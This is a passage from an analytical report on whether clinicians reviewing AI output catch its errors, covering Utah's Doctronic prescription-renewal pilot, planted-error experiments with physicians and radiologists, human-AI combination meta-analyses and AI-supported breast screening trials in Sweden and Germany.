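The rise from 91% to 97% came from the way Doctronic used its second physicians. Call the share of renewals that the first physician accepts a, and the share of the rest that the second physician accepts s. The share accepted by at least one of them is

a + (1 − a)s

Since s cannot be negative, this figure cannot be lower than a. Here a is 0.91 and the result is 0.97, so s, the share of renewals questioned by a first physician that a second approved, must be about two-thirds. A second physician who approved everything without reading it would have raised the figure to 100%.

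No second physician examined the 91 renewals in every 100 that the first had accepted, so none of those could be changed to questioned. If the second physicians had reviewed all 100 and been as demanding as the first, they would have questioned nine. Three of those are among the nine that the first physicians questioned, so the other six would be among the 91 accepted. On that assumption, both physicians would approve only 85 of the 100.

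| Rule for counting a renewal as correct | Share of renewals |
|---|---|
| At least one physician approves | 97% |
| First physician approves | 91% |
| Both physicians approve, if equally demanding | 85% |

A second opinion is still useful for deciding what to do about a disputed renewal. But second physicians who see only disputed cases can correct unnecessary objections, not find errors the first physician missed. To estimate how often the AI is wrong, they should also review a random sample of accepted renewals without knowing the first physician's verdict.

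The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. This is plausible because, by the calculation above, two equally demanding physicians would agree on whether to approve or question a renewal in 88 of 100 cases. But the five-month results cannot confirm it without second opinions on the accepted renewals. Even if the agreement rates did match, that would not show how serious the AI's errors were compared with the physicians' errors.

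### Results by October

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives later figures, which journalists obtained from the state. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or under 26%, far below the 72% in the five-month results. Nonalgorithmic does not explain the gap, but the two percentages may have different denominators, because some people presumably gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. Doctronic should publish how many requests end at each step, since patients who drop out may be the ones with complicated histories.

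Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals that raised safety concerns. If these came from the fewer than 600 completed requests, they amount to more than 2%. All 13 may have come after the first 250 cases. Doctronic has publicly reported 97% agreement and no adverse events. Those figures are consistent with the 13 disagreements if physicians stopped the renewals in time, which is the gate's purpose. In that case, the lack of adverse events is partly due to the physicians and doesn't show that the AI is safe without them.

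The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a milder account earlier in the pilot. Its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after launch, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. The page also mentions an outside red-teaming report that found weaknesses when people deliberately tried to misuse the system. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's data for the state. They should rate the severity of the 13 cases without seeing Doctronic's ratings.

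Perrone reports that in July Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase one about seven months after it began. Nonalgorithmic's November account describes the planned phases but doesn't state that phase two has started. By then the pilot had probably served more than 250 patients, so the state may be treating that number as a minimum. This would be sensible, since a patient count measures only how many people have used the service.

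### What experts caught on the drug list

Several Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists reviewed the drug list before launch, separately from the approval of individual renewals. Doctronic had already left out controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. The reviewers recommended removing more drugs that they considered too risky, and the final list omits them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes this review but does not name the drugs removed on their advice. These removals count as problems caught by pre-release review, and they protect every later patient without taking more of a physician's time.

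The experts also missed some risks. The signed list still included flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms in some people with heart disease. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns, and in May 2026, four months after launch, the state office proposed removing the drug. According to the later slides for the medical board, one drug had come off the list.

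The memo also proposed new checks for drugs that would stay:

- For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the AI would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting medicines and planned operations before each renewal. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician. Patients would also need up-to-date lab results, a physician visit after about 90 days and a physician review every six months after that.
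- For steroids such as prednisone, the AI could not renew short courses by itself. Long-term users would see a physician at 60 days and every three months afterwards.
- For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, patients would need a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician visit at 90 days.

The proposal for blood thinners addresses a concern that Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the medical board, raised with Perrone. A patient who has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription could bleed dangerously while taking one. Doctronic's original plan already required the AI to ask about new medical events and side effects, but specific questions about black stools or unusual bruising may prompt an answer that a general question would not. The visits would also restore some expert review for riskier drugs after it ends for the rest, which is better than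 relaxing approval for all 192 drugs at once.

The memo's reasoning is less convincing on medical records. The state office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or have a physician see the patient, but preferred to encourage these steps and let patients decline. It argued that full records would add little because the list already excluded drugs needing routine lab monitoring. But the same memo calls for lab results for apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel and chlorthalidone. Nonalgorithmic adds that two other listed drugs also require blood tests for safe use, levothyroxine (a thyroid medicine) and sacubitril-valsartan (for heart failure). A strict requirement would also make renewals harder for some patients, since the memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Requiring records only for drugs that need blood tests would affect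 fewer of them.

People who knew the drugs found these problems when they read the list. A physician reviewing a single flecainide renewal sees a stable patient who reports no problems, and may reasonably approve it. Someone reading the whole list can much more easily ask whether software should handle flecainide at all. Utah could have asked its medical and pharmacy boards to read the list before launch, when it would have been easy to change.

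### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April 2026 signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The members objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They warned that patients who keep renewing without that reassessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

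The state refused the next day. It said that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. It invited the board to look at concordance rates and referrals as data came in, but pointed out that the board's role is advisory.

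The first part of the reply is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it cannot justify phases two and three, because it depends on the approval that Utah plans to drop. The American College of Physicians similarly argued in a letter to the board's chair that concordance rates alone do not establish that the AI is safe for independent use. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that a law professor, Daniel Aaron, wanted the pilot suspended and redesigned. Doctronic answered the board by pointing to physician review in the first phase and promising that physicians would stay involved throughout.

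The state makes a stronger argument in its May memo, which compares Doctronic with how people get renewals now. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve requests from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The memo also cites an estimate linking failure to take medicines as prescribed with about 125,000 US deaths a year, though the pilot would help only in cases caused by trouble getting renewals. If ordinary renewals often receive less scrutiny than the board described, an imperfect AI might still be an improvement.

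It is still unclear how Doctronic's renewals compare with ordinary ones. The memo concedes that pharmacists may know their patients, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, where Doctronic's renewals are concentrated. The pilot also has not measured how often ordinary renewals go wrong. A fair test would have independent physicians judge random samples of renewals from Doctronic and local clinics, using full medical records but without knowing the source of each renewal. The state could also track missed doses, side effects and hospital visits in both groups of patients.

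Relations have improved since April. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state office and the board have formed a joint working group. The slides include a request for the board to help evaluate about 40 proposals for new pilots. This would give the board a say before launch, but the state would still make the final decision.

### Utah's other prescribing pilots

Utah has already approved further pilots. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that another company, Legion Health, may renew some psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce says that pilot is a 12-month test and that taking part is not an endorsement. A year may be too short to relax approval safely if requests arrive as slowly as Doctronic's. Doctronic completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, and at that rate even 1,250 would take more than a year and a half.

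In October 2026 the state went beyond renewals. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI can issue first-time prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case. A first prescription requires a diagnosis and a choice of drug, so results from renewals are weak evidence of how well an AI will do it. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new round also covers physical therapy after childbirth. Using outside evaluators is an improvement on Doctronic's launch, when the company's own physicians did the evaluating. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Nolla and August AI among the companies now running pilots and reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have joined.

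Mello told Stanford Law School that most of the drugs in the Doctronic pilot are low-risk, but warned that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use than first intended. Utah can limit that risk by requiring separate evidence for each new task. A renewal tool's good record should not exempt an acne tool from physician approval, and Doctronic should have to repeat phase one for any injectable drugs it adds. Matt Pavelle, another of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add some injectables once it has proved the system safe.

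## Approving AI outputs one by one: experiments with clinicians

Utah's physicians agreed with most of the AI's renewals, but nobody knows how many errors they missed. Researchers can measure how often clinicians miss errors by planting wrong advice in invented cases and counting how often it reaches the clinicians' final answers.

### Flawed advice from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, alongside their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians had access to the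 model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They judged the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with partly flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with partly flawed advice.

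These averages understate the effect of an error, because ChatGPT's advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases. If that group did as well as the first on its three error-free cases, its first-choice diagnosis was right about 62% of the time on the other three. The drop was probably larger among physicians who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT. The 62% doesn't measure exactly how often physicians caught errors, because some who avoided the error had never seen the advice.

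Qazi and colleagues conclude that the flawed advice caused automation bias even in physicians trained to use AI. One objection is that the trial shows only that wrong information leads to wrong answers, whatever its source. Physicians who relied on a textbook with three misprinted entries, or on a mistaken senior colleague, might have done just as badly. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis*, a review of AI in Alzheimer's disease, describes research in which physicians were more likely to accept correct suggested diagnoses than to reject incorrect ones. This weakness could apply to any suggestion, not just those from AI.

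To separate the two explanations, researchers could give every physician the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations, but tell a random half that the advice came from an AI and the rest that it came from an experienced colleague. It would be evidence of automation bias if physicians accepted more of the wrong advice when they thought an AI had written it. If wrong advice did equal damage under both labels, believing that it came from an AI would not be the cause. A third group with no advice would show whether partly flawed advice is worse than none, which the original trial could not measure.

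Knowing whether doctors are misled by AI in particular or by wrong information from any source helps a hospital choose a remedy more than it helps estimate the danger. A wrong diagnosis is just as dangerous to the patient if the doctor would also have believed it from a colleague. But if the problem is wrong information in general, teaching reviewers how language models fail may help less than giving them another way to check the facts.

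### Planted errors in patient messages

The physicians in Pakistan wrote their own diagnoses and could ignore the AI. Biro and colleagues (2025) used a simulated inbox to test something closer to case-by-case sign-off. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply that they could edit before sending. Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

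On average, the 20 physicians missed about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. At least 13 physicians missed each draft, and the average was also about 13, so the four must have been almost equally hard to catch. Some of the errors had serious safety implications, according to Medical Economics.

In a survey of the same physicians, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. A hospital that asks its doctors whether an AI tool is safe may therefore get a favourable answer even if they missed most of its errors.

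If the physicians introduced no errors into the correct drafts, their review would have cut the share of faulty replies from 22% to about 15%. That is an improvement, but most of the faulty replies would still have been sent. At the same catch rate, a clinic that reviewed 10,000 drafts a year, 1% of them wrong, would still send about 67 wrong replies.

Because the study had no group of physicians writing replies from scratch, it can't show whether patients would be worse off with reviewed drafts than with ordinary replies, which can also contain mistakes. Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts are also too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. Still, 19 of the 20 physicians let at least one error through, so a hospital should not assume that its own reviewers would do much better.

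### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists have a different task, since they can look at the image themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. The radiologists believed a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had written them. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

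Experience helped considerably but did not solve the problem. The table shows how often radiologists chose the right category. It also gives the break-even point calculated from those results, which is the AI error rate above which review reduces errors.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Break-even AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
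| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The figures for wrong suggestions are catch rates. The false-alarm rates are 100% minus the figures for right suggestions, or about 20%, 19% and 18%. The supposed AI was wrong on 30% of the last 40 mammograms. At these rates, review by inexperienced radiologists would have raised the share of wrong ratings from 30% to 38%, while review by very experienced ones would have lowered it only to just under 29%.

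The calculation treats every wrong category as equally bad, although a neighbouring category may make little difference to the patient. It also compares how the radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how they would have done without any. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product.

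AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes another imaging experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. When clinicians instead saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, their accuracy rose by more than four percentage points above baseline. The same kind of help can therefore improve or worsen clinicians' work, depending on the quality of the model.

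### Trials in which advice helped

Several trials have compared doctors who had unaltered AI advice with doctors who had none. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians written cases to diagnose. All could use conventional resources, and some could also use GPT-4. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that 50 physicians took part and that median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so GPT-4 may have raised scores a little or lowered them slightly. GPT-4 alone performed well on the same cases, so the physicians were not getting the full benefit of its answers.

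Advice on treatment had a clearer effect. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial in which 92 physicians from across the United States answered open-ended questions about five cases, scored with a rubric that experts had agreed in advance. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) than those with only conventional resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and some of the gain may have come from the extra thought.

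*ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023) used a before-and-after design. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor with chest pain, either a white man or a Black woman, and answered questions about risk and treatment. They then read GPT-4's advice and could change their answers, which brought their decisions closer to medical guidelines. Some physicians might have improved just by being asked to think again, but the study had no comparison group that reconsidered without advice.

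An AI draft revised by a doctor can also be better than what either would write alone. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life treatment in intensive care. An estimated 85.4% of ratings were at least 4 for AI drafts revised by physicians, compared with 64.6% for text written by physicians alone and 53.3% for unrevised AI text. Most of the trials lack this direct comparison between reviewed and unreviewed output, but the study measured the opinions of raters at one hospital, not the number of errors caught.

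Pooling the trials adds less certainty than one might expect. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians working with and without language models. Scores for diagnosis and treatment rose by an average of 4.88 points with the models, but that figure comes from two studies. The prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study might fall, ran from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of about 41. Clinicians saved no time overall. The quality of documentation improved, but about 26% to 36% of it still contained factual errors.

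### Physicians overseeing Google's AI interviews

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested whether doctors improve an AI's output, which a hospital can't learn from a trial showing that AI-assisted doctors outperform unassisted ones. They used a version of AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. This version interviews a patient but must not give them a diagnosis or treatment plan. It writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient, and a physician can check both against the full transcript. The physician then edits and sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

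Actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each scenario also went to an early-career doctor and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, both working under the same restrictions as the AI. Twenty experienced primary care physicians oversaw the results without knowing who had conducted each interview. A separate panel of physicians then judged the notes and messages before and after editing.

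The overseers accepted the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. They accepted the same share of messages from nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80% of those from early-career doctors. With oversight, the first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of the AI's cases, 63.3% of those from nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 53.3% of those from early-career doctors. Acceptance was again a poor guide to quality, since the nurse practitioners and physician assistants had the same acceptance rate as the AI but much less accurate diagnoses.

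The panel judged that the overseers' edits improved the quality of the AI's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Edits improved the diagnoses in the early-career doctors' notes in 20% of scenarios, and in the notes by nurse practitioners and physician assistants in about 17%. The break-even calculation would predict this difference, since the AI's diagnoses were better to start with.

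The overseers were better at correcting factual errors. Some of the AI's notes contained confabulations, which are details the patient had not given or the AI had got wrong. Such errors appeared at a similar rate in notes written by people, and Vedadi and colleagues report that overseers consistently corrected them. A physician can check an unfamiliar symptom in the note against the transcript, but has no document to consult on which of two plausible diagnoses is better.

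The 13 worsened diagnoses are also less certain than a count of planted errors would be, because the panel and the overseers may have disagreed or had different purposes in mind, such as billing or clear communication with the patient. Overseers complained that they couldn't contact the patient directly, as a real doctor could. Reviewing the AI's cases took about 40% less time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier study, but the overseers found it tiring, partly because the AI's notes were long. Google ran the study. The clinicians had no special training in this way of working, so the study probably underestimates what they could do.

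### Better than the person, worse than the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest comparison of people, AI and the two working together. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

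Vaccaro and colleagues compared tests with different scales using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. For example, if a doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, a doctor who follows some of the AI's advice might reach 80%, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone.

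Which of the two was better alone made a large difference. Where people were better, adding AI took performance above either alone, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 below the AI. One research team used the same experimental design and equally accurate AI for two tasks, with these results:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
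| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own answer. The people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

The type of task mattered too. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 when choosing between fixed options, but did better by 0.19 when creating something, such as text. The gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. This difference fits the end-of-life explanations, where a physician could keep the AI's good sentences and replace the bad ones, whereas a physician reviewing a drug renewal can only approve or refuse it.

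Results varied widely around these averages, and most of the experiments were not medical. Liu and colleagues later analyzed 52 clinical studies and reached a similar result. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

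Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed and found a possible reason for the poor results. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. In the typical study, participants made 30 decisions in one session without practice or feedback, so they had no way to learn when the AI was reliable.

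With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), and without feedback they did slightly worse (−0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with a loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it. None of the studies randomly varied whether people received feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Clinics may resemble the experiments without feedback, because a doctor who sends a patient a wrong reply may never hear about it.

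### Why the results differ

The experiments' results differ partly because the AI's error rate varied widely. The AI was wrong in half of the cases for one group in Pakistan, in 30% of the later mammograms and in 22% of the draft messages. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* tested emergency physicians on chest x-rays for a collapsed lung, using only cases where the AI was right. After the AI's alert, physicians ordered a CT scan for about two-thirds of the subtle cases they had at first missed. But a physician who followed every alert would have done very well in this study and badly with the mammograms. A hospital can adjust a catch rate and a false-alarm rate for its own system's error rate, at least roughly, but it can't do that with an average score.

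Reviewers do better when they can check the facts, as Google's overseers showed with the transcripts. Clinicians in the children's emergency department likewise removed most unsupported additions. Human review suits claims that can be checked against the record much better than judgements about an image or an uncertain diagnosis.

The effect of **expertise** is harder to interpret, because experienced doctors can resist good advice as well as bad. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested an AI that identified every confirmed case of a severely narrowed heart valve. Cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases before seeing the AI's advice. Their reporting changed little after they saw it, and the most experienced cardiologists changed theirs least. When reading the mammograms, by contrast, very experienced readers rejected more wrong suggestions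 without rejecting more right ones.

The time physicians have and the order in which they see the AI's answer also matter. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, probably far more than a doctor clearing an inbox would spend on one draft, and many still followed the flawed advice, so more time isn't enough by itself. When software drafts something for a doctor to approve, the doctor normally sees the draft before forming a view. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially if the AI gave an explanation.

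Most of these experiments used written cases or simulations, where no patient could be hurt. Doctors might be more careful or more rushed in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested an AI that prepared assessments of real patients for specialists, and looked for signs that doctors were copying it. A classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received an assessment from those of doctors who had not. This is mildly reassuring, but the notes would also look alike if the AI mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway, and the study planted no errors for them to catch.

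### What stronger models change

All the systems tested in these experiments are now old. The trials by Goh and colleagues used GPT-4, the trial by Qazi and colleagues used GPT-4o, and the mammogram experiment used no real AI. A follow-up to the trial in Pakistan, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1 to test warnings and confidence signals, but it still relied on planted errors.

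Results from tests with planted errors go out of date more slowly than model scores because they measure the reviewer. A physician who misses a wrong dose in a draft would probably miss the same wrong dose from a better system. But a better system would make errors less often, and those errors may be subtler. A test in which a fifth of the drafts are wrong therefore probably overstates how well reviewers will catch errors when only one draft in several hundred is wrong.

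Stronger models also make it more likely that AI alone will outperform the doctor alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when AI was the better of the two, human-AI combinations did worse than AI alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a *JAMA* essay in which Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, physicians who correct it are likely to make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some clinical workflows by 2030. Their evidence includes a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.

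The argument is serious, and Google's oversight study supports it. If the very experienced mammogram readers kept the same catch and false-alarm rates with a system that was wrong only 10% of the time, their review would raise the share of wrong ratings from 10% to about 21%. But both rates may fall when a system improves. Most of the essay's evidence also comes from simulated cases, as its authors acknowledge. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

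Average accuracy also doesn't reflect how severe errors are, and none of these experiments is large enough to show how often clinicians stop rare, severe errors. To measure this, a hospital would have to run the current model on its own cases, compare the output before and after review, and count severe errors separately.

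## Approval in routine care and health insurance

Experiments with written cases can't show what happens to patients when clinicians and AI work together every day. Studies of breast screening come closest to showing this, because researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of women through it.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared this with a workflow in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University. Radiologists still read every image and chose which women to recall for more tests.

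*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The table combines these results with the counts that ecancer reported.

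| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the drop could be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. The AI workflow also needed about 44% fewer readings, which is a strong case for using it where radiologists are scarce.

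The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening round, and some might never have harmed anyone. Finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity, because each one counts as a correct detection. Reassuringly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

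MASAI didn't measure how often radiologists caught the software's errors. The two groups differed in the number of readers, the risk scores and the marks on the images, and the trial measured the combined effect of all three. It also had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. To measure how often radiologists catch errors, researchers would have to take the cancers that the software scored low and compare how many the radiologists recalled with how many they missed.

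The MASAI result also applies only to the software version used in the trial, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. But both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under the Swedish rule, a single radiologist would have read the mammograms for the other 55%, which human readers had already missed once.

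### Alerts that German radiologists accepted or dismissed

PRAIM, a study within Germany's screening programme, recorded more of what radiologists did with the software's advice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM's results for 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram. If either found it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to recall the woman.

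The software, Vara MG, tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal and had a safety net for the most suspicious ones. The radiologist first read the image without help, and if they called it clear, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could then change their verdict or dismiss the alert. The table shows what happened after these alerts among the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software.

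| Step | Mammograms |
|---|---|
| Software rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it clear, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist dismissed the alert | 1,156 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Accepted alert led to a recall | 541 |
| Accepted alert led to a cancer diagnosis | 204 |

The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses that Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed. Radiologists dismissed 52% of the alerts they saw, involving 1,156 women. That rate alone doesn't show whether they were right, because nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. If none did, the dismissals spared them needless tests. If 5% did, radiologists dismissed alerts for 58 women with cancer and accepted only 78% of the alerts that correctly pointed to cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three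 years to find out.

Radiologists also caught some of the software's misses. It tagged 154,891 mammograms in this group as normal, but radiologists still recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. They recalled about 94 women without cancer for every cancer found, compared with about six across the whole group. Reading these mammograms caused more errors than it prevented, but a screening programme could reasonably keep reading them because a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary recall.

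Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer to read, and the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than it did without AI. The calculation can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

Reading times show that the tags changed how radiologists worked. The median was 16 seconds for a mammogram tagged normal, 30 seconds for one without a tag and 99 seconds for one with an alert. Quick reading of images tagged normal may be sensible or may be automation bias, and reading times alone aren't enough to tell which.

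The comparison between groups is weaker than in MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it to read the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to another program for the difficult ones. After statistical adjustment for this, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates were similar. The unadjusted figures were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that may never become dangerous. The researchers included Vara staff.

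### Notes and messages after the doctor signs

Screening programmes eventually find out through follow-up which women had cancer. A clinic that uses AI to draft notes and messages has no such follow-up, so it often relies on logs from the record system.

| What the log records | What a clinic can learn from it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Time between opening and approval | Whether the doctor had time to read the draft | Whether a slower doctor paid attention |
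| Words changed | How far the final text differs from the draft | Whether the changes removed errors or added them |
| Drafts discarded | How often doctors refused the AI's text | Whether the discarded drafts were wrong |

Recent studies of live use mostly report figures of this kind. Even a drop in time per note is hard to interpret, because better drafts and less careful reading would both cause it.

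Notes that doctors sign unchanged matter most for safety, because they include unread drafts as well as perfect ones. The large scribe study described earlier excluded notes with no recorded edits, which are the notes where an unnoticed error would have survived word for word.

Checks of the notes' content are less reassuring than the logs, as shown by the factual errors that Wang and colleagues reported in their pooled review. Some of those errors were probably trivial, and notes written without AI contain errors too. A clinic can estimate its own error rate by comparing a random sample of signed notes, including unedited ones, with recordings of the consultations.

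### When the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, reversed the usual order of review by having a language model check clinicians' work for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which Penda tested with OpenAI. At key points in a visit, it reads what the clinician has entered and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means the clinician should look at a warning before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

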